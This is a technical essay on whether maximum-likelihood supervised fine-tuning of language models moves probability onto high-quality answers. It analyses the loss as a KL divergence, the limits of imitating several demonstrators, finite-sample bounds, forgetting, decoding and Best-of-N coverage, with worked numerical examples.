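# Whether maximum-likelihood fine-tuning on demonstrations concentrates probability on high-quality outputs

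## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by picking one token after another. Developers first pretrain it by adjusting its parameters (its internal numbers) until it predicts the next token well across a large collection of documents. Meta's Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026).

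A pretrained model is good at continuing documents, but it is an unreliable assistant because a question on the web may be followed by another question, a joke, or a wrong answer. So developers usually train it further to imitate demonstrations, which are example answers written by people or another model in response to prompts. This is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

Whether SFT moves probability onto good answers is three questions, one for each natural baseline: the pretrained model, the demonstrations, and the best of the people or models who wrote them. The same fine-tuned model can do better than one baseline, match another and fall short of the third.

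### The loss, token by token

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_m)$ for an answer of $m$ tokens. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}).$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The model's output distribution is the set of these probabilities for every possible answer to the prompt.

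SFT follows the rule of maximum likelihood: choose the parameters that make the demonstrations as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the average negative logarithm of their probability,

$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j} \log \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\Big],$$

where the average runs over the demonstrations. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the loss on a whole answer is just the losses on its tokens added up. The three-token answer above costs 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. Pretraining minimises the same quantity with documents in place of answers. The data change between the two stages and the rule does not.

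During training, the model computes each token's probability given the demonstration's earlier tokens, never tokens it would have written itself. This is usually called teacher forcing. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a paper on the parameters of fine-tuned models, uses this term and adds that the quality and coverage of the labelled answers limit what SFT can do.

### What the loss measures when data are unlimited

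Call the source of the demonstrations the demonstrator, whether it is one person, one model or a mixture of many, and write $q(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it gives answer $y$. With unlimited data, the average over demonstrations becomes an average over $q$. Two lines of algebra then show what the loss is:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -H(q) + L(\pi)$$

$$L(\pi) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

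The average in the first line is over prompts and the demonstrator's answers. The second line rearranges the first, with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi)$ denoting its left-hand side. Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026) prove the identity in this form in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training*. $H(q)$ is the demonstrator's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are, which training does not change. The remaining term is the forward KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the demonstrator's probability to the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the model class being trained contains a model that matches the demonstrator exactly, that model is the optimum, and it gives the demonstrator's poor answers as often as the demonstrator does.

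Neither line contains a term for how good an answer is. If the judge's scores were reversed, so that the best answers counted as the worst, the loss, every training step and the finished model would stay the same. Jha and colleagues also conclude that SFT fits the frequencies in the demonstrations and does not explicitly distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, makes the more general point that text to which a language model gives high probability is typical text, which can be wrong.

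The assumption of unlimited data matters here. Many fine-tuning sets hold a single answer per prompt, so the observed demonstrator puts all its probability on that answer. *TMS* (2026), which proposes a variant of SFT, points out that the loss then gives no positive signal to any other valid answer, so long training can concentrate probability on the one reference at the expense of the rest. The paper does not claim that this must happen. What a model does with undemonstrated answers depends on how it generalises from one prompt to the next, which the formula does not describe.

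### Quality, concentration and the three baselines

The loss does not measure quality, so quality has to be defined separately. Let $r(x, y)$ be the score that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ would get from the relevant judge or test, such as a grader, a unit test or a reader. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this setup, with a score between 0 and 1 that the learner never observes. It evaluates a model by its expected score, which is the model's accuracy when questions have right-or-wrong answers.

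A model can be trained to score as well as the demonstrator or to reproduce the demonstrator's distribution, and the two goals are easy to confuse. An olympiad problem has a vast number of correct write-ups if differences in wording and spacing count, and any one of them earns full marks. Reproducing the distribution is sufficient for scoring equally well but not necessary, yet supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to do it.

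Concentration needs a threshold $\tau$ as well as a score. Define

$$C_\tau(\pi) = \Pr\big[\, r(x, y) \ge \tau \,\big], \qquad y \text{ drawn from } \pi(\cdot \mid x),$$

the total probability that the model puts on answers at or above $\tau$. Fine-tuning concentrates probability on high-quality answers, relative to some baseline, if $C_\tau$ is higher afterwards than it is for that baseline. This is different from a distribution merely becoming narrower, because a model can put nearly everything on one bad answer. It also differs from a rise in the average score. Moving probability from bad answers to mediocre ones lifts the average and leaves the share of good ones where it was.

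The baselines are these.

- **The pretrained model.** A rise here means that fine-tuning helped.
- **The demonstrations.** A rise here means that the model answers better than the data it learned from, taken as a whole.
- **The best demonstrator.** When several people or models supply the data, this is the one with the highest score, and beating it is the most demanding of the three.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the third baseline. It treats the data as an even mixture of $k$ experts, each a distribution over answers, and defines transcendence as the case where the trained model's average score exceeds that of the best single expert.

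### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one good, one mediocre and one bad. The pretrained model gives them probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. Two people, one more skilled than the other, write equal numbers of demonstrations, and the three answers appear in the combined set in proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| | Good | Mediocre | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
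| Demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Better demonstrator alone | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Weaker demonstrator alone | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Model after a perfect fit | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

A perfect fit triples the share of good answers relative to the pretrained model and gives the same share as the demonstrations. That share is a fifth of a point below the better demonstrator's, because the model has blended the better writer with the weaker one. The table is therefore consistent with both the claim that SFT made the model far better and the claim that SFT added nothing to its data.

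Using natural logarithms, the pretrained model has a loss of 1.40 and the perfect fit has a loss of 0.90, which is the demonstrator's entropy. A better model, with probability 0.9 on the good answer, 0.075 on the mediocre one and 0.025 on the bad one, has a loss of 1.21. Minimising the loss from there would make the model worse, because the probability of the good answer would fall from 0.9 to 0.6.

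That is no accident of the numbers. For any set of answers, let $a$ be the demonstrator's total probability on the set and $b$ the model's. Jha and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi) \ge a \log \frac{a}{b} + (1 - a) \log \frac{1 - a}{1 - b}.$$

They use the bound to show how heavily the loss penalises a model for dropping answers that the demonstrations contain. The bound holds for any set of answers, including the set of good ones. In that case, a loss close to its minimum keeps the model's share of good answers from being much higher or lower than the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator's share is $a = 0.6$ and the model's is $b = 0.9$, the right-hand side is 0.31, so the model's loss is at least 0.31 above the minimum, however it divides the remaining probability.

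### Getting an answer out of the distribution

Everything so far concerns the model's distribution over outputs. Users see single answers chosen from that distribution by a rule called the decoding method, and changing this rule can change the quality of the answers without further training.

Plain sampling draws each token with the probability the model assigns to it, so the fraction of sampled answers that are good equals, on average, the total probability the model assigns to good answers. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes this as a distribution with all of its mass on a single token. Greedy decoding can miss the mode, which is the most probable complete answer. For example, if the first token is A with probability 0.6 and two equally likely continuations follow it, each answer starting with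 A has probability 0.3. If the first token is B with probability 0.4 and only one continuation follows it, that answer has probability 0.4 and is the mode, but greedy decoding misses it because it chooses A first.

The decoder divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature, $T$, before turning them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. *BEAVER* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, explains that sampling approaches greedy decoding as $T$ falls towards zero, and that the tokens become equally likely as $T$ rises without limit. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) adds that temperature changes how aggressively decoding explores what the model has learned, while leaving the model itself unchanged.

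Suppose each answer in the example is a single token. At $T = 0.5$ the fine-tuned model's probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so good answers have a larger share than in the demonstrations. This depends on the good answer being the most probable one. If the good 0.6 were instead split evenly over six different answers, at 0.1 each, and the mediocre 0.3 stayed on one stock reply, the same temperature would cut the good share from 0.6 to 0.375. Greedy decoding would then return the stock reply every time.

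*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines Best-of-N as drawing N answers and returning the one with the highest score on the task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, so when the score is correctness, Best-of-N's chance of success is pass@k with $k = N$. If only the good answer in the table counts as correct, four draws from the fine-tuned model succeed with probability $1 - 0.4^4$, about 0.97. The pretrained model can also produce the good answer, but less often, so it succeeds with probability 0.59 after four draws and needs sixteen to reach 0.97. Coverage is the paper's term for how reliably a model gives good answers enough probability to be found in N draws.

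### The complaint of 2020 and the opposite expectation

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) contains the best-known statement of the problem. It describes a misalignment between maximising the likelihood of human-written text and producing outputs that people judge to be good, and names three causes.

First, the likelihood objective does not distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking the wrong synonym. The loss on each word depends only on the probability the model gives to the demonstration's word. If that word is "doctor" and the model gives it a probability of 0.7, the loss is the same whether the other 0.3 goes to "physician" or to "plumber".

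The second cause they give is that training pushes the model to put probability on every human demonstration, including the poor ones. In the table, one demonstration in ten is bad, so a model that gave the bad answer zero probability would have infinite loss.

The third is a shift in context. Under teacher forcing, the model continues the demonstrator's text, but when it generates, it continues its own, and an early mistake may leave it continuing text unlike anything in the training data. If each token has a 1 per cent chance of taking the model outside the kind of text it was trained on, it has only a 37 per cent chance of staying within it for a hundred tokens.

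These causes affect different comparisons, though the original list does not separate them. Inventing facts that no demonstrator would write and drifting into unfamiliar contexts both make the model worse than the demonstrations, and a perfect fit would eliminate them. Poor demonstrations would remain a problem even with a perfect fit, and they explain why such a model would only match its data. None of the three causes implies that SFT fails to improve on the pretrained model, and Stiennon and co-authors said that it had markedly improved performance.

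*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates the worry as an objective mismatch, in which SFT trains a model to imitate examples of good summaries without defining what makes a summary good. Both papers instead favour reinforcement learning from human feedback, which estimates a score from people's judgements and trains the model to produce outputs that score higher.

Many practitioners, however, expect good demonstrations to produce good outputs. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) define the data distribution as the distribution of high-quality responses, observe that the loss is lowest when the model matches it, and conclude that SFT should significantly improve performance. The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the data are high-quality. They also report a persistent quality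 gap between the demonstrations and their fine-tuned model's outputs.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) provided the strongest support for this expectation in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations and took its success as support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. On this view, the pretrained distribution already contains the good answers, and a few demonstrations are enough to elicit them. In a smaller experiment, filtering 2,000 demonstrations from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange raised the model's helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale. However, the filter screened for style as well as quality, so quality may not account for all of the improvement.

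Later tests support part of the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that superficial adjustments account for a significant portion of what alignment training achieves, especially in safety, but not all of it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measured how long a program must be to adapt a pretrained model to a task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent, and a program of 4,358 bits raised one of them, OLMo3-32B, to 72.2 per cent. Both results concern the gain over the pretrained model, whose existence was not disputed in the 2020 complaint.

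LIMA also contains evidence for the other side. Zhou and colleagues found that, even with excellent demonstrations, perplexity (the exponential of the likelihood loss per token, which training minimises) did not correlate with the quality of the model's outputs. They therefore chose their stopping point by hand, using 50 held-out prompts.

The two camps could in principle settle much of their disagreement by spending the same amount of money on human feedback and on better demonstrations, then comparing the results. OpenAI said in its account of the 2020 work that it had not made this comparison because of the cost.

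## Theorems for a model that can match its demonstrators

We can settle part of this disagreement without experiments. If training is realizable, meaning that some model in the class has exactly the demonstrator's distribution, and there are unlimited demonstrations, we can derive algebraically which distribution SFT converges to and how good its outputs are.

### Unlimited data and many demonstrators

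Zhang and colleagues consider $k$ demonstrators who share the same stream of prompts. For each prompt, chance picks one of them, all with equal probability, and that one writes the answer. If demonstrator $i$ gives answer $y$ with probability $q_i(y \mid x)$, the training data follow the average

$$\bar q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} q_i(y \mid x).$$

The learner can select any function from prompts to distributions, so neither the architecture nor the optimiser restricts the result. The loss is a constant plus the forward KL divergence, so its only minimum is at $\pi = \bar q$.

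Let $V(\pi)$ be the expected score of a model's sampled answers. It is a sum of probabilities multiplied by scores, so it is linear in the probabilities, and the score of an average is the average of the scores:

$$V(\bar q) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} V(q_i) \le \max_i V(q_i).$$

That line is the whole proof of their Proposition 1. A model that fits its data perfectly and samples from the fitted distribution never outperforms the best demonstrator, and it equals the best demonstrator's performance only if all the demonstrators are equally good.

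The proof does not involve the pretrained model, and it works for any score, including one that is 1 when $r(x, y) \ge \tau$ and 0 otherwise. With that score, $V$ is the concentration $C_\tau$, so the model's share of good answers equals the demonstrators' average share at every quality threshold. This is why two writers with shares of 0.8 and 0.4 produced a model with 0.6. SFT therefore puts no more probability on good answers than the demonstrations do, and usually less than the best demonstrator does.

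Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that happens to test this. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs about fictional people and places. Simulated experts wrote the paragraphs, each knowing the same fraction of the facts and making independent mistakes about the rest. When the model sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that fraction, as expected from the averaging argument. The result depends on sampling at that temperature, since Zhang and colleagues also prove that a low temperature can make a model outperform all its demonstrators.

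### When demonstrators choose their prompts

The result depends mainly on the assumption that prompts are assigned to demonstrators at random, so that each demonstrator's share is the same for every prompt. Different demonstrators can have different shares. If one wrote nine tenths of the data, the fit would be a weighted average, which still cannot exceed its largest member.

Real data often break this assumption, because lawyers write more answers about law than about cryptography. Zhang and colleagues noted that the result might then change, and Abreu and colleagues worked out how. Let $g(i \mid x)$ be the probability that the answer to prompt $x$ came from demonstrator $i$, and let $r_i(x)$ be that demonstrator's expected score on the prompt. With two demonstrators, $a$ and $b$, the fitted model's advantage over each is

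$$V(\pi) - V(q_a) = \mathbb{E}\big[g(b \mid x)\,(r_b(x) - r_a(x))\big],$$

$$V(\pi) - V(q_b) = \mathbb{E}\big[g(a \mid x)\,(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\big].$$

To beat both demonstrators, the model needs both quantities to be positive. Their sum must then be positive too, which is Theorem 2.1 of Abreu and colleagues:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0.$$

In words, each demonstrator has to answer more often where he or she is better.

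If a lawyer and a cryptographer each score 0.9 on questions in their own field and 0.3 on questions in the other's, each averages 0.6 on a test with equal numbers of both. A model fitted to their answers also averages 0.6 if the questions are assigned to them at random. If each instead writes 80 per cent of the answers in their own field, the model scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, with plain sampling and an ordinary likelihood loss.

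The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one demonstrator scores 0.9 on everything and writes 80 per cent of the data, and a colleague who scores 0.5 writes the rest, the condition is easily met, but the model scores only 0.82. The old result also still holds on any single prompt, because the model's answer there is an average over the people who answered that prompt. The lawyer's model beats the lawyer over a whole test because it also learned from the cryptographer's answers on cryptography, but its legal answers are no better than the lawyer's.

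### Finite data and the price of an inconsistent demonstrator

No one has unlimited demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed how far a likelihood-trained imitator falls short of its demonstrator when data are finite, and Joshi and colleagues adapted the analysis to a model that gives a single answer to each prompt. Their version treats all the demonstrators as one distribution $q$. It assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that training picks from a finite class $\Pi$ of candidate models, one of which is exactly $q$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the candidate under which the $n$ demonstrations are most probable. Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of the data,

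$$V(q) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{6 \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} \quad \text{if } q \text{ is optimal},$$

$$V(q) - V(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{6 \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \quad \text{for any } q.$$

A demonstrator is optimal here if every answer it gives earns the highest score available for its prompt. If answers are graded only as right or wrong and every prompt has a right answer, an optimal demonstrator is never wrong.

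Both bounds come from one fact about maximum likelihood, which concerns the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions:

$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_z \Big(\sqrt{P(z)} - \sqrt{Q(z)}\Big)^2.$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outcomes in common. Unlike the KL divergence, it stays finite when a model assigns zero probability to an outcome that can happen. Maximum likelihood reduces the squared distance between $\hat\pi$ and $q$, taken over prompts and answers together, to $6 \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. This distance must still be converted into a difference in quality, and the conversion depends on the demonstrator.

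If answers are classed only as right or wrong, the squared distance between a demonstrator that is never wrong and a model that is wrong 1 per cent of the time is 0.010. It is also 0.010 if the demonstrator is wrong half the time and the model 60 per cent of the time. The same closeness of fit therefore guarantees an error rate within one percentage point of a perfect demonstrator's, but only within ten points if the demonstrator is wrong half the time. This happens because the distance is calculated from the square roots of the probabilities. The square root rises very steeply near zero, so a model that puts even a little probability where the demonstrator puts none is a noticeable distance away.

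The proof for the optimal case makes the same point in general. Let $h(x, y)$ be the gap between the best available score and the score of $y$. A standard inequality for changing from one distribution to another gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[h] \le 2\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[h] + D_H^2(\hat\pi, q).$$

For an optimal demonstrator the first term on the right is zero, and the squared distance alone bounds the shortfall.

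Likelihood ratios explain this pattern. If a rival model gives wrong answers 1 per cent of the time and otherwise copies a flawless demonstrator, each demonstration is slightly less probable under the rival, and after about 300 of them the evidence against it is 20 to 1. If the demonstrator is instead right half the time and the rival 49 per cent of the time, the difference in quality is still one percentage point, but reaching 20 to 1 takes about 15,000 demonstrations, because right and wrong answers are both common under either model.

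The slow rate comes from the demonstrator's inconsistency more than from low quality. Foster and colleagues prove the fast rate for any demonstrator that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, even if those answers are mediocre. Their general bound depends on how much the quality of the demonstrator's answers to the same prompt varies. Joshi and colleagues use this bound to interpolate between the two rates. If the demonstrator falls short of the optimum by $\Delta$ on average, the slow term shrinks to the order of $\sqrt{\Delta \log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$. An error rate of 1 per cent therefore cuts the slow term to a tenth.

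The slow rate is not specific to maximum likelihood, since no imitation algorithm can avoid it in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with only two candidate demonstrators in which every imitation algorithm, even one that can query the demonstrator during training, has at least a one-in-eight chance of a shortfall of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The upper side of the bound matters as much as the lower for the question of concentration. The proof for an arbitrary demonstrator uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. The same limit therefore applies to how far the model's share of good answers can rise above the demonstrator's and how far it can fall below, and this limit shrinks as data accumulate. If a realizable model does better than its data under plain sampling, more data of the same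 kind will tend to remove the advantage.

### Does the shortfall grow with the length of the answer?

The complaint of 2020 included the worry that a model continuing its own text drifts away from anything it saw in training. Older theory supported this. If an imitator disagrees with its demonstrator at a fraction $\varepsilon$ of individual steps, its shortfall over $m$ steps can be as large as $R m \varepsilon$, where $R$ is the range of the total score. Foster and colleagues show that for the likelihood loss the factor $m$ is avoidable. With a demonstrator who gives one answer per prompt, their bound is

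$$V(q) - V(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

and the length of the answer appears nowhere in it.

For a language model, the reason is that the loss on a whole answer already measures how likely the model is to depart from it, even though training uses only the demonstrator's text. Let $y^*$ be the demonstrator's only answer to a prompt $x$. A model writing on its own departs from $y^*$ at some point with probability $1 - \pi(y^* \mid x)$, and the training loss on that demonstration is $-\log \pi(y^* \mid x)$. With the 1 per cent risk per token used earlier, an answer of a hundred tokens has a loss of 1.0, well above the minimum of zero. A model with a whole-answer loss of 0.01 departs from the demonstration about 1 per cent of the time, regardless of the answer's length.

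The result requires the score to have a fixed range for the whole answer, as it does when a grader marks a solution right or wrong. If every token could earn a point, $R$ would equal $m$ and the bound would again depend on length. The result also requires that the size of the model class not grow with length. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, help meet this condition because they use the same parameters at every position. A class with separate parameters for each position would have $\log |\Pi|$ proportional to $m$.

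Foster and colleagues cautiously conclude that the compounding errors people observe in language models may come from difficulty in fitting the demonstrator's distribution, because of the architecture, data or optimiser, rather than from a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. The 2020 worry still applies when a model fits its demonstrator poorly.

Their experiments support both halves of that reading. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps, the imitator's shortfall was largely independent of length. They also trained a small transformer to close sequences of brackets in the right order by imitating another transformer of the same architecture, so a perfect match was possible. In this task, the shortfall grew with length when the number of demonstrations was fixed. They attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex model, and the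 norm of the demonstrator's weights did grow with sequence length. That explanation is plausible, though the norm is only a proxy for complexity. The bracket task is also the most similar of the three to writing text, so the lack of an explicit dependence on length does not imply that long answers are as easy to imitate as short ones.

### What the bounds come to in numbers

With a million candidate models, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 demonstrations, $\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)$ is 17.5, and the bounds are about 0.011 for an optimal demonstrator and 0.10 for any other. The model is therefore right at least 98.9 per cent of the time if the demonstrator is always right, and at least about 70 per cent of the time if the demonstrator is right 80 per cent of the time.

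A class of a million candidates is tiny compared with the class of models a neural network can represent. Joshi and colleagues suggest counting a network with $N$ parameters of 32 bits each as a class of at most $2^{32N}$ members, though they call this treatment of continuous parameters crude. They suggest it for networks that score answers, but the same count applies to networks that write them. For a billion parameters, $6 \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)$ is about $1.3 \times 10^{11}$.

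| Candidate models | Demonstrations | Bound, optimal demonstrator | Bound, any demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| All settings of a billion 32-bit parameters | 10,000 | 13 million | 3,600 |
| All settings of a billion 32-bit parameters | $10^{13}$ | 0.013 | 0.12 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, so a bound above 1 is vacuous. For the billion-parameter network, both bounds are vacuous until the number of demonstrations passes roughly $10^{11}$, whereas LIMA used a thousand. The last row requires almost as many demonstrations as there were tokens in Llama 3's pretraining data.

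More careful counting tightens the bounds only so far. For a simple family of models with $d$ adjustable parameters, Foster and colleagues bound the squared distance by roughly $d/n$, ignoring logarithms. This bound no longer depends on the number of bits per parameter, but it still grows with the number of parameters, which here is a billion. Using the fact that fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model would tighten the bounds more. The earlier result on OLMo3-32B used an adaptation only 4,358 bits long. If training searched only adaptations of that length, and if one of them matched the demonstrator exactly, the bounds would start to be informative at about 18,000 demonstrations. This only illustrates what a useful theorem would need, because ordinary SFT adjusts far more than 4,358 bits and no one has shown that such a short adaptation can match a human demonstrator's distribution.

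The numbers are useless as guarantees for real models, then, but the structure behind them still explains several things.

Removing bad demonstrations raises the level that the model approaches. If it also makes the demonstrator's quality less variable, the model needs fewer examples to get close to that level. This is compatible with the success of small, carefully chosen datasets, though the theorem does not show that this is why they work.

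The step from distance to quality also still holds, because it does not depend on how models are counted. Any method that brings the model's distribution close to the demonstrator's will bring its quality close too. The distance is hard to measure in practice because the held-out loss also includes the demonstrator's entropy, which is unknown for human writers.

Finally, the converse does not hold. A model can give good answers without matching the demonstrator's distribution, as in the olympiad problem. Joshi and colleagues give an extreme example in which every prompt has two possible answers and both are correct, so a model needs no data to score perfectly. Yet if there are twice as many prompts as demonstrations, no learner can reliably reproduce the demonstrator's choices, because at least half the prompts never appear in training. This makes LIMA's finding that perplexity failed to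 track quality less puzzling, since a model can get worse at predicting the demonstrator's wording without giving worse answers.

These results assume that the model class contains the demonstrator. If it does not, the general bound of Foster and colleagues has an extra term for the mismatch between the demonstrator and the best available model, and more data do not reduce that term. Joshi and colleagues also prove that likelihood training can fail outright when all we know in advance is that the scoring rule belongs to a small set.

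### What happens to the pretrained model's behaviour

These theorems do not involve the pretrained model, but they imply how SFT changes its share of good answers. That share rises if the demonstrator's is higher by more than the error of the fit, and falls if the demonstrator's is lower by more than that error.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study the route between the two. They reduce the problem to two modes, meaning here two clusters of behaviour and not two single most probable outputs. Write $p_{\text{old}}$ for the distribution of answers that the model gave before and $p_{\text{new}}$ for the distribution in the demonstrations. The model is a mixture,

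$$\pi_\beta = \beta\, p_{\text{old}} + (1 - \beta)\, p_{\text{new}},$$

and both components are already exactly right. Training adjusts only the weight $\beta$. The model has room for both behaviours and knows both perfectly, so if it loses the old one, lack of capacity is not the cause.

Their Theorem 2.1 shows that the model loses the old behaviour. When the data contain only new behaviour, the loss $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$ rises strictly with $\beta$, the weight on the old behaviour, and has its only minimum at $\beta = 0$. Idealised gradient descent, with infinitely small steps, lowers $\beta$ continually towards zero, which they call mass forgetting.

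The mechanism is easiest to see when old and new answers never coincide. The model then gives each demonstration only $1 - \beta$ times the probability it could have given, and the extra loss is

$$\log \frac{1}{1 - \beta}.$$

This is 0.69 when $\beta$ is 0.5, 0.11 when it is 0.1, and 0.01 when it is 0.01. Moving probability from old answers to the demonstrations always lowers the loss. If the two kinds of answer overlap, some demonstrations could have come from the old component, which then gets partial credit for them. The average credit is always less than $\beta$, so the old component's weight still falls. For two bell curves six standard deviations apart, the average credit at $\beta = 0.5$ is at most 0.006. The weight collapses for any two distinct distributions, not only bell curves.

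However, this result describes the end of training, which can be far off. When answers never coincide, their equation implies that $\beta$ takes about 10 units of training time to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, but about 103 units to fall from 0.5 to 0.01. Training reduces the old behaviour more slowly as it becomes rarer, so a short fine-tuning run can leave a fair amount of it in place.

The score $r$ plays no part in any of this. If a fraction $g_{\text{old}}$ of the old answers and a fraction $g_{\text{new}}$ of the new ones are good, the model's share of good answers is

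$$C_\tau(\pi_\beta) = \beta\, g_{\text{old}} + (1 - \beta)\, g_{\text{new}},$$

which moves steadily towards $g_{\text{new}}$ as $\beta$ falls. Suppose that $g_{\text{old}}$ is 0.2. With demonstrations that are good 60 per cent of the time, SFT takes the share up towards 0.6. With demonstrations that are good 10 per cent of the time, it takes the share down towards 0.1, and the loss improves all the way. SFT does concentrate probability in this model, but on whatever people demonstrated.

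Forgetting is sometimes the purpose of fine-tuning, as when a pretrained model has a habit of answering a question with three more questions. By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning also removes a good way of answering if the demonstrators happened not to use it.

The remedy in this setting is to change the data. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that if a fraction $\lambda$ of the training examples come from the old behaviour, the best weight on that behaviour is exactly $\beta = \lambda$. They also show that an objective with the KL divergence reversed, which they use to represent reinforcement learning, preserves the old behaviour, but its target distribution explicitly includes that behaviour. SFT on data drawn from the same target preserves the same share at its optimum. The contrast they draw between SFT and reinforcement learning therefore comes, at the optimum, from what the target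 contains, not from the direction of the divergence.

The two-mode model also leaves out prompts, which is its largest simplification. A single weight governs everything the model does, whereas a real network can answer new prompts in a new way and still answer old prompts as before. The theorem describes what a perfect fit must do on one prompt with plentiful demonstrations. Whether the model keeps its old answers on prompts without demonstrations again depends on how the network generalises.

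## Theorems on whether good answers keep enough probability to be found

The theorems so far concern a single answer drawn from the model, but many users can draw several. A programmer can run fifty candidate programs against a test suite and keep one that passes, so the model needs to put only a few per cent of its probability on good programs. Chen and colleagues make this weaker requirement precise in *The Coverage Principle* and prove that maximum likelihood meets it, under conditions much like those of the previous section.

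### The coverage profile

With $q$ for the demonstrator and $\pi$ for the model, as before, the coverage profile is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(q \,\|\, \pi) = \Pr\left[\frac{q(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right], \qquad y \text{ drawn from } q(\cdot \mid x).$$

$\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the share of the demonstrator's answers that are at least $N$ times less likely under the model than under the demonstrator, so a smaller value means better coverage. In the worked example, the demonstrator's probability divided by the pretrained model's is 3 for the good answer, 1 for the mediocre one and 0.2 for the bad one. Only the good answer, which makes up six tenths of the demonstrations, has a ratio of at least 2, so the pretrained model has $\mathrm{Cov}_2 = 0.6$. No answer has a ratio of 4 or more, so $\mathrm{Cov}_4 = 0$.

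The forward KL divergence is the average logarithm of the same ratio. That average can be high because the model is somewhat inaccurate everywhere or because it is very inaccurate on a few answers, and the coverage profile distinguishes these cases.

A small value is enough for Best-of-N to work. If $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most a half, then with

$$N \ge 2M \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

draws, the expected score of the best one is within $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, for any score between 0 and 1. For $M = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that takes 93 draws. To see why, imagine throwing away some of the model's draws at random, in such a way that the survivors follow the demonstrator's distribution. This is possible wherever the ratio stays below $M$. On a prompt where the model covers at least half of the demonstrator's answers, each draw survives with probability at least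 $1/(2M)$, so the chance that all $N$ draws fail is at most $e^{-N/2M}$, which is no more than $\varepsilon$. Keeping the best of all the draws scores at least as well as keeping a survivor.

A small value is also necessary, but only in the worst case. Chen and colleagues show that for any model and any $N$, there is a score under which Best-of-N falls short of the demonstrator by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. Their construction gives the maximum score to exactly those answers that are at least $2N$ times less likely under the model than under the demonstrator, so the chance that $N$ draws from the model include one is at most half the chance that a single draw from the demonstrator is one.

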